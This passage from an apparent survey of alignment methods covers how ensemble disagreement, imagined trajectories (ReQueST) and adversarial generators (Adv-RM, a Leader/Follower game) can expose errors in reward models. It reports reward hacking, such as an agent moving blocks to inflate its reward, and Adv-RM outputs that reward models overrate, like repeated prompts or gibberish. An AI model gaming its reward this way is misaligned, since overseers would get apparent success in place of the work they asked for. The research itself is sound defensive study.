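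Near-duplicates also waste the budget. A language model that finds one contested dilemma may produce thirty rewordings of it, all with high scores, and a simple ranking would flag them all. With the split set of five models, one person's answer is expected to provide 0.57 bits, but once that answer has been taken into account, a second person's answer to the same question is expected to provide only about 0.24. The ranking gives both copies of the question a score of 0.57 because it scores them before anyone has answered either.

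Developers can group similar candidates and take only the highest-scoring one from each group, or flag a few cases at a time and retrain in between. *PRISM* (2026), a system for improving chip designs, applies the same idea to rewrites of a design. It favours rewrites with high predicted quality and high variance across the ensemble, and tries to avoid sending many near-identical ones for evaluation. Favouring high predicted quality suits a search for good designs, but in a search for errors in learned values it could keep people from examining contested actions that most of the models rate poorly.

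### Gleave and Irving's test on language models

These refinements help only if disagreement is related to error. Gleave and Irving tested whether it is for language models in 2022, hoping to make human feedback cheaper and better. They estimated that one person would need more than four years of full-time work to make 100,000 comparisons at five minutes each. They also cited an earlier project that had collected 60,000 comparisons of summaries. Its model learned to copy the opening sentences of an article, probably because labellers under time pressure had treated copying as a quick sign of accuracy. If fewer comparisons were needed, people could spend longer on each.

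Gleave and Irving built reward models from language models with 117 million, 417 million and 1.3 billion parameters, which were small even at the time. They tested the reward models on 50,719 further comparisons of Reddit summaries, and on 2,284 comparisons of news article summaries to see how the models did on unfamiliar material.

For the active-learning experiment, they used the 417-million-parameter model. The program drew 16 comparisons at random, chose one of them, received the human label for it, and repeated this until it had 4,096 labels. They tried four ways of choosing:

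- at random;
- by uncertainty sampling, which takes the comparison with a predicted probability closest to 0.5;
- by Thompson sampling, which picks a member of the ensemble at random and takes the candidate that it scores highest;
- by the highest variance among the members' predicted probabilities.

Across five training runs, none of the other methods produced a significantly more accurate reward model than random choice.

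Gleave and Irving attributed the failure of uncertainty sampling to label noise. A prediction near 0.5 may mean that the model needs more data or that people are divided, as the five-model example shows. In their data, label noise varied greatly between comparisons and was often large enough to obscure the model uncertainty. Uncertainty sampling would then use many of its labels on comparisons where the answer was nearly random. But selecting by variance, which is supposed to exclude label noise, did no better.

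The 417-million-parameter model was well calibrated when trained on the full dataset, so poor calibration was not to blame. A model is calibrated if, for example, people choose the answers it gives a 70% chance of winning about 70% of the time. But a model can be calibrated overall and still be wrong about individual comparisons. Suppose the true probability is 0.9 for half of the comparisons and 0.3 for the other half. A model that gives 0.6 every time is perfectly calibrated but off by 0.3 on every comparison. If every member of an ensemble does this, the variance is 0 on every comparison.

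They measured error on individual comparisons against synthetic labels from an oracle, a model trained on all the human comparisons, whose predictions they treated as the truth. The error on each comparison was the KL divergence between the ensemble's prediction and the oracle's. The highest rank correlation between variance and error was 0.36, reached with 42 members on the news articles. They calculated that disagreement accounted for at most 13% of the variation in error.

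As a rough illustration, suppose that variance and error, suitably rescaled, follow a joint bell curve with a rank correlation of 0.36. Flagging the 10% of cases with the most disagreement would then catch about a quarter of the 10% with the largest errors, while flagging the same number at random would catch a tenth. Formenti and colleagues also compared variance with error, and their ensemble and method are discussed later.

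Gleave and Irving concluded that the poor estimates largely caused the active-learning result. They doubted that the variance rule alone was at fault, because Christiano and colleagues had succeeded with a similar rule on robots and games. On Gleave and Irving's reading, that work improved efficiency in about three quarters of its tasks. Most earlier successes with ensembles used networks trained from scratch, without a shared pretrained network that would make the members similar.

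They could not rule out that the comparisons were all about equally informative, in which case no method could have beaten random choice by much. They had also studied only one fairly narrow task. They extrapolated from the slow improvement with ensemble size and guessed that thousands of members might be enough. To get that many compactly, they suggested hypermodels, which are networks that generate the weights of other networks.

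### Tests of newer reward models

Experiments from 2025 and 2026 suggest that uncertainty can locate errors better than Gleave and Irving found. These experiments don't overturn the finding that labels on the most uncertain cases are no better for training a reward model than labels on random ones.

The best evidence on locating errors comes from Xu and colleagues, who trained a single preference model with 8 billion parameters on 6,766 human comparisons. Its final layer gives an uncertainty estimate that rises the further a case lies from the training data. The estimate reflects how much the output would vary across all the final-layer weights that are plausible given the data, much like disagreement within an unlimited ensemble of final layers on one language model. When the uncertainty was above a threshold, the system passed the comparison to DeepSeek-R1, a slower and more accurate reasoning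 model.

The preference model's accuracy fell as its uncertainty rose. On RewardBench, a standard set of 2,985 comparisons, its average accuracy was 87.3%, while DeepSeek-R1's was 92.3%. Sending the most uncertain 42.5% of comparisons to DeepSeek-R1 raised accuracy to 91.6%, closing 86% of the gap between the two models. Sending the same number at random raised it to only 89.1%, closing 36% of the gap. The pattern was similar on RM-Bench, a harder set designed to expose models that judge by style.

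RewardBench's safety questions were an exception. Uncertainty-based selection raised accuracy on them from 89.4% to 90.0%, but random selection raised it to 91.6%, possibly because the model was confident about some of the questions it got wrong. This is only one category in one benchmark, and the RM-Bench safety questions showed a small difference the other way. The shortfall is still a concern because confident mistakes about safety are among the errors that developers would most like people to see.

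In these tests, DeepSeek-R1's verdict replaced the preference model's prediction, and Xu and colleagues did not retrain the preference model on the verdicts. They note that retraining would complete the active-learning cycle. Their results therefore show that uncertain predictions are worth checking, but not that the checked cases make especially good training data.

Melikidze and colleagues tested the effect on training directly. For each prompt, their system chose two answers from a pool written by 30 language models. One selection rule, InfoMax, picks the pair with the widest gap between the lowest and highest plausible probability that one answer beats the other, regardless of how good the answers are. They trained a new reward model on the resulting labels and tested it on RewardBench 2, where the untrained starting model scored 0.290. InfoMax added 0.297 to that score, and random selection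 added 0.278. The difference of 0.019 is just below the 0.02 they count as significant.

| Test | Selected by uncertainty | Selected at random |
|---|---|---|
| RewardBench accuracy, 42.5% of comparisons passed to a stronger judge | 91.6% | 89.1% |
| RM-Bench accuracy, 44.1% of comparisons passed to a stronger judge | 81.9% | 77.1% |
| RewardBench 2 gain for a reward model trained on the labels | +0.297 | +0.278 |
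| Average gain on four other benchmarks for a policy trained on the labels | +0.016 | +0.046 |

For training policies, the labels chosen by InfoMax were clearly worse than random ones. Melikidze and colleagues did better with DeltaUCB, a rule that selects pairs where one answer might plausibly be much better than the other. It added 0.339 on RewardBench 2 and 0.120 on the other benchmarks. They argue that large differences in quality give a cleaner training signal than small differences between two strong answers. If so, the best cases for improving a model's general accuracy may not be the ones on which its values are most in doubt. People building a loop to find value misspecification might reasonably accept slower benchmark progress in exchange for more of the doubtful cases.

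*Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) also found no significant advantage over random choice, in this case when training policies directly on preferences without a separate reward model. The selection rule chose prompts on which the policy's answers had high entropy, then took the pairs of answers with the largest gap in implied reward. It used no ensemble, and each cycle took about 20 times as long as with random selection. The rule seemed to help one fragile model with 2 billion parameters. Under one of the judges, that model's score on general benchmarks fell by an average of 9.55 points with random selection, with large swings between runs, but hardly changed with the active rule. Because entropy mixes model uncertainty with label noise, this result is weaker evidence about ensembles than the InfoMax comparison.

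However, Duan and colleagues benefited from choosing cases by disagreement when they trained heads to check steps in mathematical solutions. A mathematical step is usually either right or wrong, so its label is probably much less noisy than a choice between two summaries.

*RewardUQ* evaluated uncertainty estimates directly, without using them to choose labels. It compared an ensemble of 20 small heads, an ensemble of eight adapters that modify the whole language model, a method that randomly switches off parts of one network, and a single head with a statistical estimate of the uncertainty in its weights. The language models ranged from 0.6 to 32 billion parameters. A prediction counted as confident if the plausible ranges for the two answers' scores did not overlap. Methods were ranked higher for confident correct predictions and lower for confident wrong ones.

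No method was best in every case. The choice of starting model had a large effect, and methods that put new heads on a frozen network did much better when that network had already been trained as a reward model. The gap between predicted and observed preference rates was typically below 10 percentage points. Larger models brought diminishing returns, which *RewardUQ* attributes to overconfidence. As the models grew, the share of confident correct predictions rose faster than the share of confident wrong ones fell. Using a bigger model therefore still leaves some errors about which the model shows no uncertainty, and these matter most to a disagreement-based loop.

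A model may also be poorly calibrated when it is used outside the conditions it was trained for. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) discusses AI judges that should ask for guidance when they need it. It notes that training on the target data with a suitable loss produces calibrated predictions, but that judges adapted from general-purpose language models lack this advantage. *Know What You Don't Know* (2025) reports that models estimating whether a partial solution will lead to a correct answer consistently overestimated the chance of success without an added calibration step, especially on harder problems and for weaker solvers. The members of an ensemble could share such a bias without disagreeing.

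These experiments used benchmark comparisons or answers that language models had written to existing prompts, and none searched for unusual cases. Few of those comparisons and answers may reveal a real difference in values. Gleave and Irving warned that their own experiments may understate the benefit of active learning because they chose from a fixed pool, and newly constructed pairs of summaries could be more informative than any already in the dataset.

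## Generating hypothetical behaviour in simulated environments

Developers can only score candidates they already have. Suppose a five-against-one trolley dilemma arises once in 10,000 journeys. A log of 1,000 journeys has about a 10% chance of containing one, and if it contains none, nobody will flag the dilemma. A longer log may not help, because a policy trained on a reward model tends to repeat whatever already scores well. Leike and Reddy describe a test in which agents found the goal straight away and stopped exploring, so nobody labelled the trap at the other end of the map.

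ReQueST (reward query synthesis via trajectory optimisation) avoids this problem by constructing imaginary behaviour in a model of the environment. A trajectory is a sequence of states and actions, such as a car's positions and the driver's steering movements.

### How ReQueST constructs a question

The method that Reddy and colleagues propose works as follows.

1. Model the environment. The developers record trajectories, for instance by having the agent act at random, and train a generative model on them. For any trajectory τ, this model gives a probability p(τ), based on how likely the starting state is and how likely each later change of state is.
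2. Construct a trajectory. An optimiser adjusts the states and actions of an imagined trajectory, a little at a time, to increase J(τ) + λ log p(τ). Here J(τ) is the ensemble's disagreement, averaged over the steps of the trajectory, and λ is a weight on realism.
3. Ask a person to label each step of the trajectory as good, unsafe or neutral.
4. Retrain every network in the ensemble on all the labels so far, and return to step 2. The person decides when the predictions are good enough to stop.
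5. Deploy an agent that plans ahead. It uses the environment model to forecast the results of possible actions and takes those with the highest predicted reward.

The ensemble had four networks, which differed only in their random seeds. Disagreement was the average KL divergence of the networks' predictions from their mean prediction. Each label had a fixed reward, which in one task was 1 for good, 0 for neutral and −10 for unsafe. If the networks on average give a state a 70% chance of being good, 20% of being neutral and 10% of being unsafe, its predicted reward is 0.7 − 1.0, or −0.3, so the planner ranks it below a state that is certain to be neutral.

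The realism weight λ determines how strange a question can be. If a dilemma is 10,000 times less probable than a routine case, its log p is lower by 9.2. With λ at 0.01, the dilemma receives an extra penalty of 0.09. With λ at 0.1, the extra penalty is 0.92, which is more than the 0.69 that a disagreement score reaches when the networks split evenly between two confident answers. The search would then select something ordinary instead.

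### Three searches that don't use disagreement

The networks can also all make the same error, which a search for disagreement will miss. In each round, ReQueST therefore constructs three more trajectories, each time replacing J with a different objective. The table shows what each search can find and which areas it covered in a navigation task where an agent had to reach a goal and avoid a trap.

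| The search maximises | What it can find | Where it looked in the navigation task |
|---|---|---|
| Disagreement | Cases that the networks label differently | The edges of the goal and the trap |
| Predicted reward | Useless or harmful behaviour that the networks agree is good | An empty corner beyond the goal, and later the goal itself |
| Negative predicted reward | Unsafe states that are rare in the data, and harmless states that the networks wrongly treat as unsafe | Inside the trap |
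| Distance from labelled trajectories | Unfamiliar regions, whatever the networks predict there | The corners of the map |

Searching for high predicted reward matters most for finding errors that all the networks share. The predicted reward can be close to its maximum of 1 only if every network is nearly certain that the state is good, so disagreement there must be close to zero. In the navigation task, the starting data included neutral states in the lower left of the map and good states in the goal, a little further up and to the right. The reward model extrapolated that states even further up and to the right were also good. An agent trained on it would have gone past the goal into an empty corner, a simple case of reward hacking. The search found that corner, the simulated user labelled it neutral, and later high-reward queries moved into the goal.

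Searching for low predicted reward adds examples of danger that an agent pursuing reward would seldom produce. The novelty search is most useful early on, when the ensemble has been trained on too few labels for its disagreement to be very informative.

Reddy and colleagues removed each search in turn to see how much it contributed. In the navigation task, only removing the disagreement search worsened results. Removing it also worsened results in a digit-recognition task, where the novelty search helped at first but later wasted labels on images that looked much like earlier ones. In a car-racing game, the low-reward search mattered most, because the agent rarely drove off the road without it. Disagreement was therefore the most useful signal in the two simpler tasks but not in the most complex one.

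### The navigation experiment

The navigation task used a square map with the goal near the lower-left corner and the trap near the upper-right corner. The agent started at the lower left during training, but in the test it started at the upper right and had to get around the trap. Reddy and colleagues compared ReQueST with two methods that drew their queries only from trajectories in the training environment. One generated these trajectories with an agent that pursued the current predicted reward, and the other with random movements.

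ReQueST's reward model recognised all of the unsafe states in a separate set of trajectories, although the agent had never visited an unsafe state. The other methods learned to recognise none of these states, and their agents failed 75% of the time. ReQueST's deployed agent never entered the trap, but it reached the goal in only roughly 60% to 80% of attempts in Leike and Reddy's plots.

Reddy and colleagues designed the task to favour imagined queries. They programmed the environment model by hand instead of learning it, and each query was a single jump that could land anywhere on the map. They simulated the user, as in all their experiments, here with a program that knew the true labels. Much of the gain came from being able to ask about any position on the map, since asking about randomly chosen positions also worked, though it took more labels. When the agent started the test from the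 same corner as in training, ReQueST did no better than the other methods and sometimes worse. Constructed cases are useful when the policy will face situations that the training environment rarely produces.

### Questions that people can't interpret

The best realism weight differed between the three tasks. In the navigation task, Reddy and colleagues tried only the two extremes. With no weight on realism, the agent learned the task. At the other extreme, the optimiser could choose actions but the environment model determined the states that followed, so the search could not reach the trap. In the digit task, a moderate weight worked best. The agent was trained on the digits 5 to 9 and tested on 0 to 4, so the search had to depart somewhat from the training images. In the car-racing game, where training and test conditions were the same, the most realistic setting worked best.

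Those results leave out what is probably the main reason for wanting realistic questions, which is that people can't answer unrealistic ones reliably. Kevin Lang and Eric Baum ran into this problem in 1992, when they tried to train a neural network to recognise handwritten digits by having people label images that an algorithm had constructed. A typical image was a shapeless smudge somewhere between a 5 and a 7. People could not label such images reliably, and the attempt failed. Training on real digits does not make networks agree about a smudge, so a search for disagreement will tend to find smudges. If people are forced to choose a label, their more or less random answers become training data.

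Reddy and colleagues used the same kind of task, but their simulated user was a program that labelled each image according to the most similar digits in a labelled collection, so it always had an answer. Their finding that some loss of realism helped with digits therefore doesn't show that it would help with human judges, who might have been as puzzled as Lang and Baum's.

Weighting realism more heavily can help, but in the car-racing game the constructed trajectories were incomprehensible even with high weights. Reddy and colleagues restricted the search further by starting each imagined drive from a real recorded position and keeping each later frame close to what the environment model predicted. For images, they also searched over short lists of numbers instead of individual pixels. A decoder trained on real images turned each list into a picture, which made noise less likely.

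All of these remedies keep the questions closer to what the environment model has learned, so they also make it harder to construct a dilemma unlike anything in the recordings. A single weight can't separate unlikely but meaningful cases from meaningless ones, because it penalises both for being improbable.

### A test with human contractors

In *Safe Deep RL in 3D Environments using Human Feedback*, Rahtz, Varma and colleagues (2022) tried a version of ReQueST with data from real people. The agent had a first-person view of a three-dimensional arena, where it had to collect three apples, one of them behind a gate that opened when the agent stepped on a button. In some versions it could fall off the edge of the arena. In others it had to avoid touching two blocks. The distance between the blocks determined the reward that an ordinary learning agent received, so such an agent could tamper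 with its own reward by moving them.

Twenty contractors spent 160 hours exploring the arena, with instructions to stay safe, and the environment model was trained on their 15,000 trajectories. In the original experiments, the agent gathered data by acting randomly, which could take it into danger, and the contractors' trajectories addressed this problem. Labelling took only ten hours. Contractors watched short imagined clips and drew a curve showing how well the agent was doing at each moment. They drew 500 curves for random trajectories, then 100 for trajectories with the highest predicted reward and 100 for those with the lowest.

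The study did not use disagreement to choose any of its queries. It therefore tests whether people can usefully judge imagined behaviour, but not whether disagreement is a good way to choose that behaviour.

In the arena with the edge, Rahtz and colleagues used ReQueST to train a competent agent with 3 to 20 times fewer falls than a standard reinforcement-learning agent. Even in its best case, the standard agent fell more than 900 times before it learned not to. The only falls during ReQueST's training were mistakes the contractors made while exploring. When Rahtz and colleagues removed every trajectory that contained a mistake and repeated the process, the final agent was about as safe as before. It was less capable than the standard agent, collecting an average of two apples instead of three.

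With the blocks, the result was reversed. The standard agent pushed them apart to set its reward permanently high and collected hardly any apples. Only ReQueST's agent could do the task, because it had learned from the contractors' curves that going near the blocks was bad.

The form of the labels made a large difference. When contractors used the three labels from the original method instead of curves, the agent barely managed to eat one apple. Only about 10 of the 500 random clips showed the agent eating an apple, so the reward model had few successes to learn from. With curves, every approach to an apple provided some information.

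The clips were often hard to read. Apples flickered in and out of view, and in long clips the scene sometimes turned into a jumble of colours. Contractors had instructions to draw a zero when a clip was too blurred to follow, the same value they used when no apple was in view. Unintelligible clips therefore entered the training data as neutral ones. Letting contractors discard such clips would have kept these labels out. Rahtz and colleagues suspected that poor images caused most of the reward model's mistakes, and thought a better design for the environment model would help more than extra data.

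They also found a case of reward hacking that these queries had not prevented. To encourage the agent to eat apples instead of standing next to them, they had added a programmed bonus for when the predicted reward was high and then suddenly fell. This fall was meant to show that the agent had eaten an apple, since apples vanish when eaten. The agent learned to walk up to an apple, turn sharply away, and repeat. The searches optimised only the learned reward, without the bonus, so nothing directed them towards this behaviour.

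Rahtz and colleagues note two limits on learning from imagined clips. First, if a robot holds a porcelain cup over a stone floor, there is almost no intermediate state between safe and broken for a person to mark as dangerous. Second, people have to recognise unsafe behaviour when they see it, and they may miss subtle tampering by more capable systems.

### Disagreement as an exploration bonus

Developers can also reach unfamiliar states without an environment model, by rewarding the policy for going where the reward models disagree. Liang, Shu and colleagues (2022), in *Reward Uncertainty for Exploration in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, trained a policy on

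total reward = average predicted reward + βₜ × standard deviation of the predicted rewards

The average and standard deviation are taken over the ensemble's three networks. If the networks predict 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1 for some action, the average is 0.5 and the standard deviation is about 0.33. Liang and colleagues set the bonus's initial weight, β₀, at 0.05, so the bonus for this action starts at about 0.016. A bonus of that size can change which action a policy chooses when the predicted rewards are nearly equal, but not when all three networks predict a much lower reward for one of the actions. The weight shrinks during training according to βₜ = β₀(1 − ρ)ᵗ, where t is the number of training steps and ρ is the decay rate. At ρ = 0.0001, one of the rates they tried, the weight halves about every 6,900 steps.

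Because raw reward scores can differ between networks that make the same predictions, Liang and colleagues limited every score to between −1 and 1. This keeps such differences small but doesn't eliminate them.

Tests of the bonus used simulated robot-arm tasks, where a program compared clips according to the true reward. With 500 comparisons, the success rate at closing a door was 80% without the bonus and 100% with it. In a button-pressing task with 10,000 comparisons and a different learning algorithm, the rate rose from 35% to 51% with the bonus. In the tasks used to compare bonuses, this one also led to faster learning than three others that rewarded unfamiliar states or surprising outcomes without reference to preferences. The results are averages of only five runs, and some varied widely. At unlocking a door with 2,500 comparisons, the rate rose from 64% to 80% with the bonus, but the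 standard deviations were 45 and 40 percentage points.

This approach avoids blurred clips, because the person judges behaviour that actually happened. But it brings back the danger that ReQueST was designed to avoid, because the policy gets a bonus for driving into a ditch if the networks disagree about whether that is bad. That is acceptable in a simulator, where Liang and colleagues ran their experiments, but not on a real road.

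### Questions about behaviour the policy never produces

A clear question can get an informative answer that still doesn't help the policy in training. Hu, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Query-Policy Misalignment in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, studied this problem in methods that choose clips from a store of everything the agent has done so far. In a simple navigation task, the clips with the highest disagreement usually came from places that the current policy no longer visited. Labels on those clips may improve the reward model overall, but they have little effect on the policy's next update because the policy learns from the rewards for what it does now.

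Hu and colleagues addressed this by asking only about recent behaviour, usually the last ten trajectories. They chose clips from these at random and used a single reward model instead of an ensemble. They also trained the policy more heavily on recent experience and cut each labelled clip into several shorter ones to get more training data. On six simulated walking and running tasks, the combination clearly outperformed two methods that selected clips by disagreement and used the same number of labels. Asking about recent behaviour helped even without the other changes, but the full benefit also required training more heavily on recent experience. Performance fell when 20% or 50% of the queries were drawn from all stored behaviour instead.

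This is a serious challenge to choosing cases by disagreement if the aim is to learn a known task with few labels, but less so if the aim is to find errors in learned values. Hu and colleagues illustrate a badly timed query with a robot that is trying to pick up blocks while its overseer tells it not to harm people. The advice doesn't help with gripping, but most people would want the robot to have it before it worked near anyone. In their experiments, a program gave the preferences and success was measured by performance on the training task, so an answer that would matter only in a later situation counted as wasted.

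Asking only about recent behaviour also makes rare cases very hard to find. If a dilemma occurs in one trajectory in 10,000, the last ten trajectories have about a 0.1% chance of including it.

*DUO*, a method Feng, Jiang and colleagues presented in 2025, brought disagreement back into the choice of relevant clips. For each stored trajectory, they added up the log-probabilities that the current policy gives to its actions. They drew clips only from trajectories with above-average totals, and a higher total made a trajectory more likely to be chosen. An old trajectory can therefore still be used if the policy would still act that way, whereas a rule based on age alone would exclude it. They then discarded pairs on which every network favoured the same clip, ranked the others by the gap between the highest and lowest predicted probability, and took one pair from each group of similar pairs.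 In simulated walking and robot-arm tasks, the method did better than earlier ones with the same number of labels.

Feng and colleagues chose the gap partly to reduce the burden on the people answering, since uncertainty sampling tends to pick pairs that are hard for anyone to judge. The usual experiments don't show this burden because they use simulated users, which answer hard pairs as easily as any others.

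Their candidates still came from recorded behaviour, so the method can't flag a situation that has never occurred. ReQueST's high-reward search is a possible compromise because it constructs roughly what a policy would do if it optimised the current reward model without restraint. People can then judge that behaviour before any policy adopts it. The forecast is imperfect, though. Even after including such trajectories, Rahtz and colleagues found that the reward model's error on held-out labels poorly predicted the agent's performance. They thought one reason was that the labelled trajectories did not necessarily cover the states the agent went on to visit.

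## Training language models to find contested comparisons

ReQueST's optimiser could adjust an imagined drive a little at a time, but text can't be adjusted this way because changing even one word is too large a step. Researchers working with text instead train a language model, the generator, to write answers that preference models disagree about. The training resembles ordinary reinforcement learning from human feedback, except that a disagreement score replaces the reward.

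A simpler method is to sample answers from an untrained generator and keep the most contested pair. *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (2026) does this with sixteen answers to each prompt. It computes the variance of 100 ensemble predictions for every pair and sends the pair with the highest variance to a simulated judge. But a small sample can easily miss rare answers, a concern that *General Exploratory Bonus for Optimistic Exploration in RLHF* (2025) also raises about ordinary policy training. Training the generator can help even if the most contested answers never appear at first, because the generator can start from mildly contested answers and build on them.

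### Keeping the text readable

A generator can easily make preference models disagree by writing something unlike anything in their training data. Gibberish may do this as well as a moral dilemma, much as the smudged digits did for Lang and Baum. The generator could also find one contested dilemma and then write little else. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) lists tasks, from translation to code generation, in which training on reward alone made a language model's output less fluent and less varied.

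The usual remedy is the KL penalty, here measured against a reference model, normally a frozen copy of the generator's starting point. In practice, as *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* explains, developers estimate the penalty from the generated text itself. They add up the log-probabilities that each model gives to the words of an answer and take the difference. The generator is then trained on

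disagreement − β × [log P(answer, generator) − log P(answer, reference model)]

Suppose disagreement runs from 0 to 1 and β is 0.01. If the generator writes an unusual but sensible answer 1,000 times as often as the reference model would, the difference in log probability is 6.9 and the penalty is 0.069. If it writes a string of gibberish e²⁰⁰ times as often, the penalty is 2, which is more than the maximum disagreement of 1. Like the realism weight in ReQueST, the penalty also discourages sensible but rare answers.

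A stricter method is to limit the choice of words directly. Pathmanathan and Huang (2025), in *Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself*, started from a language model trained to write answers that people prefer. At each step they considered only its most probable next words and favoured those that lowered the reward model's score, to produce good answers that the reward model underrates. They warned that minimising the score alone could still give incoherent text, so they added a term for fluency. Their method uses no ensemble, so it could in principle find an error that every member of one would share. It relies instead on the restricted answers still being good.

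Two readable answers still make a poor question if they are nearly identical, because people can't choose between them reliably. *Active Query Synthesis for Preference Learning* (2026) accounts for this when choosing questions by modelling how reliable a person's response to each would be. It looks for options that are similar but distinguishable.

### Adv-RM

The method called Adv-RM, which Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025) presented in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, trains a generator to find answers that one reward model overrates. That model is the target, and a second reward model acts as a check on it. The simplest objective would be the size of the gap between their scores. But both models might like an answer and differ only about how much, so the generator is trained on

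target's score − λ × second model's score

as long as the target scores the answer above a threshold. Below the threshold, the generator gets a much lower reward, which rises with the target's score. Bukharin and colleagues set the threshold at the target's average score for ordinary answers to the same prompt, and tried values of 8, 10 and 12 for λ.

Suppose λ is 10 and both models' scores are scaled to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. One answer gets 5 from the target and 1 from the second model, and another gets 1.5 and −2. The first answer has the larger gap, 4 against 3.5. But the formula gives the first answer −5 and the second 21.5, so training favours the answer that the second model scores low.

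One round of Adv-RM has four steps.

1. Train the generator, starting from an ordinary assistant model.
2. Keep the answers that the target scores above the threshold and for which the formula gives an unusually high value, more than 1.96 standard deviations above the average for ordinary answers.
3. Pair each of these with an ordinary answer that the target scores above average, and label the ordinary one as preferred.
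4. Add about 1,000 such pairs to the original human comparisons and train a new reward model from scratch.

The printed objective has no KL penalty, which suits Adv-RM because it is meant to find strange text that a reward model wrongly scores highly. Bukharin and colleagues ran Adv-RM against three leading reward models and had four annotators compare 50 pairs for each method, without knowing which method had produced which answer. An attack succeeded if the target model scored the generated answer higher than the ordinary one but the judge preferred the ordinary one.

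| Target | Example of what it overrated | Success, human judges | Success, DeepSeek-R1 as judge | Success, Llama 405B as judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork 27B | Answers that only repeat the prompt | 100% | 99% | 99% |
| Llama-Nemotron 70B | Gibberish in the middle of a long answer | 83% | 71% | 24% |
| Nemotron-4 340B | Answers with no punctuation | 79% | 76% | 82% |

With human judges, no rival method succeeded more than 24% of the time. One rival trained a policy for too long on the target's score, which often produced good answers with minor quirks such as excessive formatting. The threshold and the large λ were both important. In a test where another reward model supplied the true preferences, the full method succeeded 93% of the time, compared with 16% without unequal weights and 0% without the threshold.

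The attacks transferred weakly, if at all, between targets. This is encouraging for a method based on disagreement, since a second model can expose a failure only if it doesn't fail in the same way.

Bukharin and colleagues found that after two rounds of retraining their own 8-billion-parameter reward models, the attack no longer worked. Policies trained on the new reward models kept improving for two to three times as many steps before reward hacking set in, though their best performance was only slightly better. The score on RewardBench rose from 83.3% to 84.0%. Adding many more than 1,000 pairs made the policies worse, perhaps because the generated answers were too alike. The process used about three times as much computing as ordinary training. Bukharin and colleagues acknowledge that it misses bad answers that all the reward models rate highly.

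Adv-RM labels the new pairs automatically, and some labels will be wrong. At the success rate human judges found for Nemotron-4 340B, about a fifth of the labels would lack human support. *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* (2026) similarly notes that some of its own generator's high-scoring answers are good, so treating them all as bad would add label noise.

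A more serious problem arises when the models disagree about values. Suppose the target has learned the consequentialist's rule for trolleys and the second model has learned the deontologist's. When diverting the trolley would kill one person and save five, the target gives "divert" a high score and the second model gives it a very low one. Adv-RM would label "divert" as the worse answer and train the new model towards the deontologist's rule, without anyone having asked the person whose values it is meant to represent. Automatic labels are reasonable for gibberish, which almost nobody would defend, but when the dispute is really about values, somebody has to ask that person which answer is better.

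### The Leader and the Follower

Formenti and colleagues designed their search to supply questions for people. It uses two language models, neither of which is rewarded for favouring a particular answer. The Leader answers a prompt, and the Follower reads both the prompt and the answer, then writes an alternative. Five preference models predict which answer people would prefer, and the variance of their predictions is the Follower's reward and the Leader's penalty. The Follower therefore learns to write alternatives that make the comparison contested, and the Leader learns to write answers that make this difficult.

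Economists call this a Stackelberg game, in which one player commits to a move and the other responds after seeing it. With x for the prompt, y for the Leader's answer and y′ for the Follower's, the Leader minimises and the Follower maximises

average Var(x, y, y′) + β × KL(Leader, starting Leader) − β × KL(Follower, starting Follower)

The signs differ because the players have opposite objectives, so each KL term penalizes the player that drifts. The two penalties can have different weights, but Formenti and colleagues used the same weight for both.

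They proved that the game has exactly one solution for a finite list of possible prompts and answers, and derived a formula for it. The Follower responds to each of the Leader's answers by giving every alternative its starting probability times exp(disagreement/β), rescaled so that the probabilities add up to one. This is the formula for the best policy in ordinary training, with disagreement in place of the reward. The Leader gives each answer its starting probability times exp(−V/β), rescaled in the same way, where V is how much disagreement the Follower can get against that answer, minus the Follower's own penalty.

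Suppose someone asks how to tell his grandfather that an illness is terminal. The Leader starts with two equally likely answers, "tell him plainly" and "first ask how much he wants to know", and the Follower starts with two equally likely alternatives to each. The alternatives have disagreement scores of 0.4 and 0 against the first answer, and 0.1 and 0 against the second. With β at 0.1, the Follower learns to respond to the first answer with the alternative scoring 0.4 98% of the time. V is about 0.33 for the first answer and 0.06 for the second, so the Leader learns to give the second answer 94% of the time. The Leader therefore rarely gives the plain answer, even though people's judgment would have been most useful there.

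Formenti and colleagues trained the Leader anyway because a Follower facing a fixed opponent may learn tricks that work only against that opponent. To test this, they trained a second Follower against a fixed Leader and gave both Followers 541 prompts with requirements that a program can check, such as a length limit. The Follower whose Leader was also being trained met all the requirements on 35.1% of prompts, compared with 28.3% for the other. The test measured only instruction-following, so it doesn't show which Follower finds more errors in the preference models.

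A language-model judge also preferred the Leader's answers 54.9% of the time to those of a policy trained by another game-based method to write preferred answers, and 50.7% of the time to those of a second such policy. Formenti and colleagues call this performance an unintended benefit.

They also proved that their training algorithm converges to the solution when the prompts and answers fit in a table and the Follower learns faster than the Leader. The proof doesn't cover large language models, and early training runs were often unstable. They dealt with this by starting both players at the same learning rate and gradually raising the Follower's to 2.5 times the Leader's.

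Training ran for 500 steps. Each step used four prompts, with four Leader answers to each prompt and four Follower answers to each Leader answer, which makes 64 comparisons. The algorithm raised the probability of a Follower answer if it scored better than the average of the other three written against the same Leader answer. Both players and all five preference models started from the same small language model, with 1.5 billion parameters. Formenti and colleagues multiplied the variance by four, so that the highest possible score was 1, and set β at 0.0005. At that setting, the penalty for gibberish that the Follower writes e²⁰⁰ times as often as its reference model is 0.1, which equals the score for a variance of 0.025, a level that few ordinary comparisons reached.

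The preference models stayed fixed throughout. By contrast, *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) trains the generator and the reward model against each other. The generator corrupts correct reasoning steps, and the reward model learns to catch the errors. This works when people can establish whether a step is correct, but nobody yet knows the right answers to the comparisons that the Leader and Follower produce.

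### What counts as an error

Disagreement is a stand-in for the thing Formenti and colleagues want to find, which they call an adversarial triplet. A triplet is a prompt with two answers. It is adversarial if it meets two conditions:

- the average prediction of the ensemble favours one answer and the true preference favours the other;
- the true preference is more than a margin ε away from 50%.

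If people prefer the first answer with probability 0.9 and the five models assign it 0.35 on average, the triplet is adversarial for any margin ε below 0.4. If the true probability is instead 0.52, the triplet is adversarial only for ε below 0.02. A larger ε excludes near-ties, where getting the order wrong hardly matters.

Checking either condition requires the true preference, which is unavailable during training, so Formenti and colleagues flag comparisons by variance alone. They set the threshold at the 90th percentile of variance among the comparisons that the two players produced before training, and used it for both the untrained and trained players.

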